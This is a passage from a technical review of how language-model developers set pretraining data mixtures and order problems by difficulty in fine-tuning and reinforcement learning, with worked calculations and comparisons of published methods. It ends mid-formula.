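To set the data mixture for a run of D tokens, a developer chooses a weight p for each of the m sources, with no weight below zero and

p_1 + p_2 + … + p_m = 1

If source i makes up a proportion p_i of a training run of D tokens, the model trains on p_i × D tokens from that source. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static mixing, which keeps the same proportions throughout training, from dynamic mixing, which changes them during the run. Switching to a curated mixture late in training is a simple form of dynamic mixing.

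Developers cannot train a full-size model on every possible mixture of data sources. If the proportions vary in steps of ten percentage points, three sources allow 66 mixtures and 17 sources allow over five million. Developers therefore either set the proportions by a rule or use small models to search for a good mixture.

### Rules that need no search

The simplest rules are to sample every source equally or in proportion to its size. Temperature sampling is a compromise between them:

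p_i ∝ (share of all tokens)^(1/T)

At T = 1, each source's weight is proportional to its size, and as T grows the weights approach equality. If the smaller of two sources holds 10% of the tokens, it gets 18% of the weight at T = 1.43, the setting for the multilingual model mBERT, and 34% at T = 3.33, the setting for XLM-R.

The size of a source limits its weight in the mixture. If source i has N_i tokens and the developer is willing to make k passes through them in a training run of D tokens, its weight can't exceed k × N_i/D. Earlier work found that about four passes through the same text do little harm. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues studied this limit in more than 2,000 training runs. A scarce source needs enough weight for the model to get adequate exposure to it, but not so much that the model overfits to repeated examples.

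### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, set the weights using two small models. They worked with the Pile, which has 22 sources, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train a 280-million-parameter reference model on the Pile's default mixture.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, on batches drawn equally from all sources. At each step, compute the excess loss for each source, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's, counting negative values as zero.
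3. Multiply each source's weight by e^(excess loss), then rescale the weights to sum to one. The weights determine how much each source counts in the proxy's next update.
4. Average the weights over the whole proxy run and use them to sample data for the large model.

A high loss might only mean that a source is full of unpredictable text. The reference model's loss gives a rough idea of how much of that text a small model can learn to predict, so the method uses it to favour sources where the proxy model can still improve. Using only the proxy's loss or only the reference model's loss worked less well.

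DoReMi raised the weight of Pile-CC, the Pile's general web text, from 11% to 61% and cut scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture took 75,000 steps to match the accuracy on five tasks that the same size of model reached after 200,000 steps on the default mixture, which Xie and colleagues report as a 2.6-fold speedup. The two small models used to set the weights took 8% of the large run's compute, and including it lowers the speedup to about 2.2-fold.

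DoReMi's results depend on the starting point and the proxy. On another dataset, with only eight sources, the weights from its first round did about as well as equal weights. The weights from its second round did as well as those that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks. A billion-parameter proxy favoured a different source, OpenWebText, and gave a speedup of just under 2x.

Later comparisons were less favourable. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained billion-parameter models on the 17 Pile sources still available. DoReMi's mixture averaged 46.8 on 14 benchmarks, compared with 45.1 for the Pile's own proportions, but training on Pile-CC alone gave the same average as DoReMi. *RegMix* rescaled DoReMi's published weights to fit the remaining sources, which may have put DoReMi at a disadvantage. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider set of mixing methods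 and found that none consistently beat stratified sampling, which draws equally from every source.

### Predicting the best mixture from many small runs

RegMix replaces DoReMi's single adaptive run with many runs at fixed proportions. Liu, Zheng and colleagues drew 512 random mixtures, centred on the natural sizes of the sources, and trained a tiny model on a billion tokens of each. They fitted a regression that predicts loss from the proportions, used it to score many new mixtures, and averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted loss. Scoring a million mixtures takes under ten seconds on an ordinary processor.

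A small example shows how the regression works. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, point out that statisticians have long solved the same problem for food recipes and chemical products. Their formula for three sources is

loss = b_1 p_1 + b_2 p_2 + b_3 p_3 + b_12 p_1 p_2 + b_13 p_1 p_3 + b_23 p_2 p_3

Say a developer trains six small models on web text, code and mathematics, and measures the following losses (invented for illustration).

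| Web | Code | Mathematics | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.60 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.10 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.30 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.35 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 3.45 |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 3.95 |

The three pure runs give b_1, b_2 and b_3 directly. If the effects of web text and code were purely additive, the half-and-half run would give 3.85, but the result was 0.50 lower. In that run p_1 × p_2 is 0.25, so b_12 is −0.50/0.25 = −2. The same calculation gives −2 for web text with mathematics and −1 for code with mathematics.

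The fitted loss is lowest, at 3.31, for a mixture of 60% web text, 30% code and 10% mathematics, which none of the six runs used. Equal thirds would give a fitted loss of 3.44. Without the product terms, the lowest fitted loss would be for web text alone, because a weighted average can never be lower than its lowest member.

Predicted loss changes little near the best mixture. If noise had raised the web-and-code result from 3.35 to 3.37, the best mixture would shift only to 60% web text, 28% code and 12% mathematics. A limited supply of mathematics also raises the predicted loss very little here. With 5 billion tokens of mathematics and a limit of four passes, mathematics can't exceed 5% of a 400-billion-token run. The best mixture under that limit is about 61% web text, 34% code and 5% mathematics, and its predicted loss is still 3.31.

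With 17 sources the formula has 153 terms, so real searches need many more runs. When Mao and Du fitted the formula to RegMix's published runs, several sources that looked weak alone were useful when combined with others, especially web text. Their simulations suggest that choosing the trial mixtures systematically instead of at random would have reduced the number of runs needed by about a quarter.

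RegMix used decision trees rather than this formula. Its predicted ranking of 64 unseen mixtures had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ranking of billion-parameter models trained on them. A model trained on its chosen mixture scored 47.3, half a point above one trained on web text alone. The best mixture for small models may not stay best in far larger runs.

### Mixing laws

A data mixing law assumes a particular curve. In the version that Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, adapted from earlier work by Ye and colleagues, the loss on one task is

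c + exp(a_1 p_1 + a_2 p_2 + … + a_m p_m)

The constant c is a floor on the loss, and each a_i determines how the weight of source i affects the loss above that floor. Moving ten percentage points of weight from source 2 to source 1 multiplies the loss above the floor by exp(0.1 × (a_1 − a_2)). If a_1 is 1 lower than a_2, this move reduces the loss above the floor by 9.5%.

For a single task, this formula always selects only the source with the lowest a. It produces a mixture only when the developer averages several tasks with different best sources, or limits repetition. This may be why fitting a separate curve to each of 52 tasks led to a better mixture, with a loss of 0.765 bits per byte on the correct answers, compared with 0.774 when one curve was fitted to the average of all tasks.

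Chen, Murray and colleagues developed Olmix for the Olmo 3 models and tested each step of the procedure. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources, and they recommend at least 3 × (m + 1), or 75 runs for 24 sources. Their proxies had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens each. Rankings from proxies that size had a correlation of 0.90 with those of billion-parameter models, while one-million-parameter proxies managed only 0.73. (RegMix's "1M" models did better than this suggests, but Chen, Murray and colleagues found that in the public code they are closer to 15 million parameters.)

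The choice of curve depends on how many runs are available. Decision trees still fitted poorly after 118 runs, whereas the mixing law was the best of six options from about 75 runs onward. Earlier papers used different numbers of runs, which may explain why each recommended a different curve.

Penalizing departures from the natural proportions produced a better billion-parameter model than taking the exact minimum of the fitted loss curve, even though it made the predicted loss worse. The fitted curve contains errors, and a search without the penalty tends to choose proportions for which the curve predicts too low a loss.

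Projects also keep adding and revising datasets, and each change could require a new search. Olmix can instead freeze the ratios among the unchanged sources and treat them as a single source. If three sources have weights of 25%, 25% and 50%, and a new source is given 60% of the total, the old weights become 10%, 10% and 20%. Over five updates that ended with 64 sources, a partial version of this method needed 272 proxy runs instead of 832 and kept 98% of the improvement.

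In a billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the best mixture from that version matched the performance of sampling by size in 3.05 times fewer steps. That figure comes from the best of three repeats. The researchers also evaluated the mixture on the same kind of task loss that the search had minimised, so the saving on other tasks could be smaller.

### Current large searches and cheaper substitutes

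Marin, an open project that builds language models, shows how large these searches have become. It trained the first phase of its earlier 8-billion-parameter model on about 93% web text, 6% code and 1% mathematics, roughly in line with the size of each source. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes Marin's newer pipeline, Datakit, which starts with 152 open datasets. After removing duplicates and benchmark answers, Datakit sorts documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, which makes 200 buckets. The team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of these buckets, more than the minimum of 603 that Olmix's rule gives for 200 buckets. It then fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the mixture weights.

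Because the buckets include quality bands, the same regression also determines how much low-quality text to keep, which makes it partly a data selection method.

CLIMB, which Diao and colleagues introduced in 2025, chooses its proxy runs more selectively. It trains an initial batch, fits a regression to the results, and draws the next batch from the region of mixtures with the best predicted results. A typical search has rounds of 64, 32 and 16 runs.

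Other methods avoid training a model for every mixture. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures*, train one small model per source and estimate a mixture's performance by combining the models' predictions in the mixture's proportions. Feeding this estimate to a linear regression raised the correlation between predicted and true rankings of mixtures from 0.65 to 0.95. On its own, the estimate matched earlier regression methods with a third of the compute.

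*Decouple Searching from Training* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages the models' parameters instead. Its method, DeMix, trains a copy of a shared base model on each of seven datasets, always mixed half-and-half with general text. To estimate a mixture of 60% web text, 30% code and 10% mathematics, DeMix would add 0.6 of each parameter in the web model, 0.3 in the code model and 0.1 in the mathematics model. This works only if the copies' parameters stay close to the base model's. Leaving out the general text lowered the ranking correlation from 0.79 to 0.65.

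To check the estimates, Li, Zhao and colleagues trained 96 models on 50 billion tokens each. Merging reached an average correlation of 0.81 with the results after 211 billion tokens of training, while ordinary proxies took 1,344 billion to reach 0.82. Both were much worse at ranking the best quarter of mixtures, where a developer needs accuracy (0.59 for merging and 0.57 for ordinary proxies). On general-knowledge and common-sense tests, the correlation in that quarter was zero for merging and 0.03 for ordinary proxies.

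*FastMix* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) needs only one proxy model. Like DoReMi, it multiplies each source's loss by a weight and adjusts the weights during training, but it raises a source's weight when that source's gradient points the same way as the gradient on a validation set, meaning that a step on that source would also reduce the validation loss. Tan, Wu and colleagues report a search time of 1.3 GPU-hours, 550 times less than RegMix and 55 times less than CLIMB, and an average score of 48.2 on RegMix's set of 14 benchmarks. The signal reflects the effect of only one step, so it could undervalue a source that helps slowly.

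### Changing the proportions during the run

RegMix uses only the final loss of each proxy run. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the rest of the loss curve to build a schedule of mixtures. Its regression predicts the loss at the next checkpoint from the current step, the current loss and a candidate mixture. The main experiments change the mixture five times, each time to the candidate with the lowest predicted loss.

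The developer can compute the whole schedule in advance or update it with losses from the real run. Those losses need a correction, because a billion-parameter model has a lower loss than a proxy a thousandth of its size. Zhao, Miao and colleagues multiply the observed loss by 1,000^0.05, or 1.41.

Their comparison with RegMix nearly isolates the effect of changing the mixture over time. Each target model had a billion parameters and trained on 25 billion tokens from the same 17 sources with the same settings. The table gives average scores on 13 benchmarks.

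| Mixture | 128 proxies | 512 proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Static (RegMix) | not tested | 47.41 |
| Schedule set in advance | 47.93 | 48.09 |
| Schedule updated during the run | 48.15 | 48.44 |

The Pile's own proportions scored 44.80. Finding a good static mixture therefore gained 2.6 points, and letting it vary added another 0.7 to 1.0.

Even that smaller gain may not come entirely from the timing, because the schedules also changed the overall proportions. RegMix's static mixture was 87% web text. The schedule set in advance began with the Pile's proportions, about a quarter web text, and raised the share to 55.5% in the second segment. If its six segments were equally long, its average could not have exceeded 80% even if the other four were all web text. A fair control would train on the schedule's average proportions throughout, but the paper doesn't include one.

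The gain is also based on single runs. All 26 variants of the method beat the static mixture, but they were all compared with the same static run, so every variant would look good if that run scored unusually badly by chance. When the mixture changed three times instead of five, the schedules set in advance gained only 0.06 and 0.14 points.

Another possible explanation is that the schedule returned to a high share of web text later in the run. The search minimises loss on web text, so the model may have benefited from finishing on similar text.

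### Counting the proxy runs

The compute a search uses, as a fraction of the compute for the training run that follows, depends heavily on the size of that run. The table compares each search with the run its developers used to test it.

| Search | What it trains | Cost relative to the test run |
|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | Two 280-million-parameter models | 8% |
| RegMix | 512 models, nominally 1 million parameters | 2% of operations, about 147% of GPU time |
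| Olmix, partial reuse | 272 models, 30 million parameters | 24% |
| DeMix | Seven 1.7-billion-parameter models | About 420% |

FLOP counts can greatly understate the GPU time needed to search for data proportions with tiny models, because such models use a GPU inefficiently. Liu, Zheng and colleagues estimate that the RegMix search takes 3.5 × 10^18 FLOPs, but Zhao, Miao and colleagues measured about half an hour on one GPU for each proxy model. Training 512 proxies therefore takes about 256 GPU-hours, compared with 174 for the billion-parameter target model.

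Counting the compute used by the search lowers Olmix's multiplier from 3.05x to about 1.75x. With 832 proxy runs and the same speedup, the search would use up the entire saving. But for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens, 272 of these proxies add less than 0.1% to the compute, so almost all of the saving would remain if the mixture works equally well at that size. DeMix is also meant for large runs. Its search used over four times as many tokens as the 50-billion-token test run, but about 1% as many as the 22-trillion-token dataset its developers released.

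### The target decides which mixture wins

The target used to search for a data mixture can matter more than the search method. RegMix minimised loss on Pile-CC because, across 64 models, that loss tracked benchmark scores better than loss on Wikipedia or any other source. Pile-CC is web text, so using it as the target favours mixtures with more web text. Most of RegMix's tests, like the OLMES benchmarks that Patel and Han used, consist of questions in ordinary prose, so code counted for little in the evaluation.

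Li, Zhao and colleagues tested each mixture on three kinds of benchmark. The table shows average scores for 1.7-billion-parameter models after 50 billion tokens. The last column averages each mixture's three rankings against the 96 reference models, so lower is better.

| Mixture | General | Code | Mathematics | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 59.01 | 18.34 | 9.62 | 36.67 |
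| Chosen by hand | 58.13 | 24.58 | 14.18 | 42.33 |
| CLIMB, 28 proxies | 59.20 | 20.01 | 10.52 | 30.00 |
| DeMix, 56 merged proxies | 58.56 | 21.79 | 19.26 | 29.33 |
| DeMix, 224 merged proxies | 58.77 | 22.49 | 15.76 | 24.00 |

CLIMB's mixture is best on the general tests, the hand-chosen mixture on code, and DeMix's mixture with 56 proxies on mathematics. DeMix's mixture with 224 proxies is not the best in any of the three areas, but it has the best average rank, which its search optimised.

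Averaging the scores instead of the ranks changes the result again, putting DeMix with 56 proxies first at 33.2. The hand-chosen mixture, last by average rank, almost ties with DeMix's 224-proxy mixture at 32.3. It ranks poorly mainly because of the general tests, where it placed 94th despite scoring only about one point below the best mixture. A developer who cares about programming would have good reason to choose it.

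## Difficulty ordering in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answers.

Difficulty is easier to define in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning than in pretraining. A readability formula gives only a rough estimate of which web pages will be hard for a model, but a developer can measure how often the model solves a problem. In reinforcement learning, that success rate also determines how much the model can learn from the problem.

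### Why a problem needs mixed results

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, has the model make several attempts at each problem. Suppose a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the problem, even though the eight attempts take as much compute as any others.

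If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts includes both a success and a failure is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with a signal | Groups of 16 with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% |
| 25% or 75% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The problems that are most useful for training change as the model improves. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time gives a signal in only 8% of groups. At a 50% success rate, almost every group gives a signal, and at 99% the share falls back to 8%. A developer who always trains on problems with mixed results therefore moves from easier problems to harder ones without setting an order.

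Many problems in ordinary training sets give no training signal. In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 mathematics problems from a popular set and had two models attempt each one 50 times. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 34% of the problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so on 25.8%. In *Act Only When It Pays*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that the share of useful problems kept falling as they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, to around 20% late in the run.

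The model may learn little even from a group that contains both successes and failures. Zhang, Mei and colleagues proved that when the success rate p is below 25% or above 75%, the signal-to-noise ratio of the update from N attempts is less than 4Np(1 − p). With eight attempts at a 1% success rate, this limit is 0.32, so noise dominates. At that success rate, the limit exceeds 1 only with 26 or more attempts.

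### Discarding groups and trying again

The filter that takes the least compute is to measure the starting model's success rates and drop the problems it always or never solves. But these measurements become outdated as the model changes during training. *Learning Like Humans* (2025) calls this "Difficulty Shift" and proposes re-ranking only the next batch with the current model, which takes less compute than re-ranking the whole dataset.

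*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, filters during training instead. Its "dynamic sampling" works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of problems and generate 16 attempts at each.
2. Check the answers and discard every group that is all right or all wrong.
3. Draw more problems until there are enough mixed groups to fill the batch.
4. Update the model on those groups.

Adding dynamic sampling raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, from 42 to 50. This was the largest gain from any of five changes to plain GRPO, though it was measured with the other four already in place.

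The finished system beat an earlier DeepSeek model, built on the same base model, with half as many training steps. This count includes only parameter updates and leaves out the discarded attempts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that dynamic sampling normally takes several sampling steps for each learning step, for instance five. If 80% of groups give no signal, the model must generate five groups for each one it keeps. Half as many updates would then require 2.5 times as many attempts as a run without the filter.

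ByteDance's developers acknowledge that dynamic sampling requires extra sampling but say it did not significantly affect overall training time. In systems like theirs, all the chips wait for the longest answers to finish, so extra short attempts may add little delay. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, reports that dynamic sampling substantially increased the computation required.

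### Predicting difficulty before spending attempts

A developer can avoid most of the discarded attempts by identifying useless problems earlier. SPEED, the method in *SPEED-RL*, first makes four to eight attempts at each problem. It skips the problem if these are all right or all wrong, and otherwise makes the rest, for a total of 24 in the main experiments.

Suppose the model can't solve three-quarters of the problems and solves the others half the time. To find one useful problem, dynamic sampling with groups of 24 makes about 96 attempts on average. SPEED with eight screening attempts per problem makes about 48, of which 32 are spent screening four problems and 16 are further attempts at the useful one.

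GRESO, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, needs no screening attempts because it uses each problem's history. Over 90% of the problems that gave no signal in one pass through the data had also given none in an earlier pass. GRESO therefore skips a problem with probability

1 − q^z

where z is the number of groups in a row that have given no signal and q is a setting between 0 and 1. With q at 0.5, the method would skip a problem 87.5% of the time after three such groups. It never drops a problem for good, because about 20% of those that had once given no signal later became useful.

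| Method | Model size | Compared with | Reported saving | Discarded attempts counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32 billion | DeepSeek's earlier model | Half the updates | No |
| SPEED | 1.5 and 7 billion | DAPO and a method without filtering | 3.3x less time on average | Yes |
| GRESO | 1.5 and 7 billion | Dynamic sampling | Up to 2.0x less time | Yes |

The SPEED figure needs the most caution. Since September 2025, the paper has carried a note from its authors that they are investigating an issue and that the results may change. The savings also vary widely with the test set. In one pair of training runs, SPEED reached the target score 5.0 times as fast as DAPO on AIME but only 1.1 times as fast on a held-out set of problems.

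By late 2026 there were many variations on these methods. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) cites one called Pilot-Commit, whose developers report reaching a target accuracy with 2.3 to 4.0 times fewer attempts than DAPO. The method in *Selective Rollout* (2026) stops a group partway through when its attempts look too similar. In *Actor-Curator* (2026), a second model learns which problems to choose, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way needed fewer steps than one trained on randomly chosen problems. The step count does not include the compute used to run the second model.

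The benefit can also be very small. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) repeated its runs with many random seeds, unlike most of this research. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a filter targeting a 50% success rate improved the result by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one targeting 25% gave no improvement over ordinary GRPO. The available problems already had an average success rate of about 40%, so there may have been little for the filter to improve. A developer should therefore measure the share of groups without a signal before adopting any of these methods.

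### Fixed orders from easy to hard

A simpler approach is to sort the problems once and train from easy to hard. This can help a lot when the alternative is to train only on hard problems. Suppose a problem has four steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If it masters each step before the next is added, it needs only about ten attempts for a first success at each stage, or about 40 in all. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves a result of this kind, in which the amount of training a curriculum needs grows in proportion to the number of stages.

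A shuffled dataset also contains easy problems, so sorting by difficulty may be unnecessary. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, using artificial arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty they could set exactly. They trained models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, using both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with the same number of updates for every order. No order consistently beat random sampling.

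Mordig and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1-billion-parameter model on problems that required combining up to ten facts. The model solved 4% of the ten-fact problems before reinforcement learning and 94% afterwards, whether the training problems came in random order or from easy to hard. On problems with 16 or more facts, which were harder than any in training, it solved 53% after random ordering and 52% after easy-to-hard ordering. The researchers compared only final accuracy, so they could have missed a curriculum that reached the same accuracy sooner.

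Supervised fine-tuning is a cleaner test of order because the model trains on fixed answers and every example gives some signal. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on the same 20,000 mathematics examples and changed only the order. They sorted the examples by each of ten measures of difficulty, including the number of reasoning steps and the model's confidence, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy. The table shows accuracy after sorting by the number of reasoning steps.

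| Model | Test | Shuffled | Easy to hard | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | GSM8K | 53.52 | 54.30 | 56.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MATH | 21.68 | 25.78 | 19.53 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 60.35 | 59.77 | 65.62 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 18.75 | 16.41 | 17.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 62.50 | 60.35 | 70.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 18.55 | 21.88 | 20.31 |

Neither easy-to-hard nor hard-to-easy ordering was consistently best. Hard to easy gave the best results on GSM8K for all three models. On the harder MATH test, easy to hard was best for two models and shuffling was best for the third. Other difficulty measures gave different patterns.

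Many of these differences could be due to chance. Each test had 512 problems, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about two points. The main results also include 300 comparisons with a shuffled run, so some will look large by chance. Llama's gain of 8.4 points on GSM8K is still large, but a developer could not have known beforehand which difficulty measure and sort direction would produce it. The cosine learning-rate schedule also gave the last examples in each run less influence.

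### How training on one difficulty affects another

Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They ask how much a training step on problems of difficulty j improves the model on problems of difficulty i, compared with a step on difficulty i itself. For small steps, the answer is approximately

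Re(i, j) = (g_i · g_j) / (g_i · g_i)

where g is the gradient at each difficulty and the dot multiplies two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. They call this ratio Relative Transfer. At 1, training on difficulty j helps with difficulty i as much as training on i directly. At 0.3 it helps 30% as much, and a negative value means that it makes the model worse at i.

One study fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three tasks under three schedules. The mixed schedule, one of the three, orders examples from easy to hard but replaces half of each stage with randomly chosen ones.

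| Task | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| iGSM (artificial mathematics problems) | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Code | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

In Sudoku, training on the hardest puzzles also made the model much better at easier ones, so training could end on hard puzzles without the model forgetting the rest. This transfer was much weaker in the other two tasks, where the model did better if easy examples kept reappearing during training. Dai and colleagues saw similar forgetting in pretraining.

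Ding and Ye then used Relative Transfer, estimated from eight examples at each difficulty, to adjust the proportions every 25 steps. This method scored 23.1% on Sudoku, 42.8% on iGSM and 61.9% on code, the best result on all three. The evidence is weak for iGSM and code, which had only 200 test problems each. On code, the method beat random order by 1.2 points, or two or three problems. Measuring transfer still seems a better way to choose an order than assuming easy to hard will work, because it takes little compute and uses the developer's own model and data.

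### How much of the total compute is at stake

Choosing problems well mainly reduces the time spent generating attempts. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that generation took 49% of the time for a training step in one workload and 58% in another with longer answers. Earlier measurements that they cite range from about 70% to over 90%. If generation takes half the time, cutting it by a factor of 2.4 speeds up the whole step by 1.41x. If it takes 90%, the speedup is 2.1x.

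Savings in attempts or time also overstate the savings in FLOPs. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. Suppose 80% of groups give no signal and all attempts are equally long. Dynamic sampling then generates five tokens for each one used in training, which takes 16 operations per parameter in total. A perfect predictor of useful problems would reduce this to one generated token and eight operations per parameter, so it would need a fifth as many attempts but half as many operations.

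Reinforcement learning is only part of a model's training. By Wen and colleagues' figure, everything after pretraining took less than 5% of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, so halving the compute for reinforcement learning would have saved at most 2.5% of the total, a multiplier of 1.03x. Reinforcement learning's share is probably larger for newer reasoning models, but developers have published little about it. If it were 30%, halving it would give a multiplier of 1.18x for the whole model.

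## Carrying results from small models to frontier runs

Most of the pretraining savings described so far come from experiments on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate of about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs for pretraining a frontier model. That is roughly a million times the compute of Dai and colleagues' largest run on sorted data, which trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens.

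### Three ways a saving can change with scale

Suppose a curriculum teaches a model something that would otherwise take an extra 2 billion tokens to learn, and then has no further effect. This saves 20% of a 10-billion-token run but only 0.02% of a 10-trillion-token run. A recipe that improves the scaling law's constant saves the same fraction at every scale, while one that improves its exponent saves a larger fraction as runs get larger.

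If the old recipe has a reducible loss of A × C^(−γ) and the new one A′ × C^(−γ′), with the same irreducible loss, the multiplier is

f(C) = (A/A′)^(1/γ′) × C^(1 − γ/γ′)

If γ′ is 5% larger than γ, the multiplier grows by about 12% with every tenfold increase in compute. The table shows the compute saved in each case for a model of fixed size, starting from the same 20%.

| Ordinary run | Head start of 2 billion tokens | Fixed ratio | Exponent 5% larger |
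|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 billion | 2% | 20% | 28% |
| 1 trillion | 0.2% | 20% | 36% |
| 10 trillion | 0.02% | 20% | 42% |

A comparison at one budget is consistent with all three columns. Adding a second budget ten times larger is enough to identify a head start, because the multiplier drops from 1.25x to 1.02x. Telling a fixed ratio from a growing one is much harder. On Gundlach and colleagues' curve, an error of 0.01 in the loss at 10^20 FLOPs shifts the multiplier by about 9%, nearly as much as the 12% growth to be detected. Distinguishing the two requires finished runs at several budgets, spread over two or three orders of magnitude, and a fit that allows the two exponents to differ.

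The speedup in the long training run in *Stacking Your Transformers* fell from 1.53x at 400 billion tokens to 1.31x at 700 billion, which looks more like a head start than a fixed speedup. If those are the ordinary model's token counts, stacking saved 139 billion tokens at the first point and 166 billion at the second, where a fixed 1.53x speedup would have saved 243 billion. The curriculum effects that Elgaar and Amiri measured had largely disappeared by 410 million parameters, so they may not amount to even a head start in a large model.

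Some gains do grow with compute, such as the one Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers over an older type of network. A change of data can also alter the scaling exponent. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filters that remove text on a subject the developer doesn't want the model to learn. Loss on that subject then fell more slowly with compute, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as they grew. That was the aim, but a filter that removes useful text by accident could have the same effect.

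### How often small models pick the right data

A developer who uses proxy models to compare datasets only has to assume that if one dataset beats another in a small model, it will also do so in the large one, even if the multiplier changes.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the dataset that does better in a small model also does better at 1 billion parameters, judged by the average score on OLMES. The study trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with three random seeds and 100 tokens per parameter, for a total of 1,050 models. Across the 300 possible pairs of datasets, rankings from 150-million-parameter models were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each 150-million-parameter run took about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run, because compute grows with the square of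 model size when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed.

Some of the errors probably come from noise in the large runs. Scores from repeated 1-billion-parameter runs had a standard deviation of up to two points, so some pairs may have no clear winner. The errors are also likely to be in pairs with close scores, where a wrong choice makes little difference to performance.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a curve through results from several model sizes, and none beat using a single small size for the same compute. Curve fitting should in principle do better, because it can show that one dataset is about to overtake another. They saw the curves cross often but found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

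How well small models predicted the winning dataset depended heavily on the benchmark. They needed very little compute to predict it on ARC Easy and far more on HellaSwag. On programming tests, small models rarely produce a correct answer, so accuracy is close to zero for every dataset. Using the probability that the model gives to the correct answer instead made about 80% of predictions right. This change did not help with mathematics tests.

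Rankings can also change with run length. The table shows how well ordinary proxies matched the 50-billion-token reference models in the DeMix tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues.

| Tokens per proxy | General tests | Code | Mathematics | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 4 billion | −0.24 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| 8 billion | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
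| 12 billion | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

Rankings of data mixtures based on short runs were good for mathematics but almost random for general knowledge and common sense. Scores in those two areas differ little between mixtures, so noise may account for much of the failure.

The choice of learning rate can also reverse which dataset looks better. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM and on a version of it with more duplicates removed. DCLM gave better results at one common learning rate and worse results at a slightly higher one. Large projects tune the learning rate to their data, so comparing datasets in small runs at one fixed learning rate may favor a dataset only because it suits that rate.

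Their remedy is to train the proxies with a tiny learning rate. For a single step of size η, the change in validation loss is approximately

−η × (g_val · g) + (η²/2) × (g^T H g)

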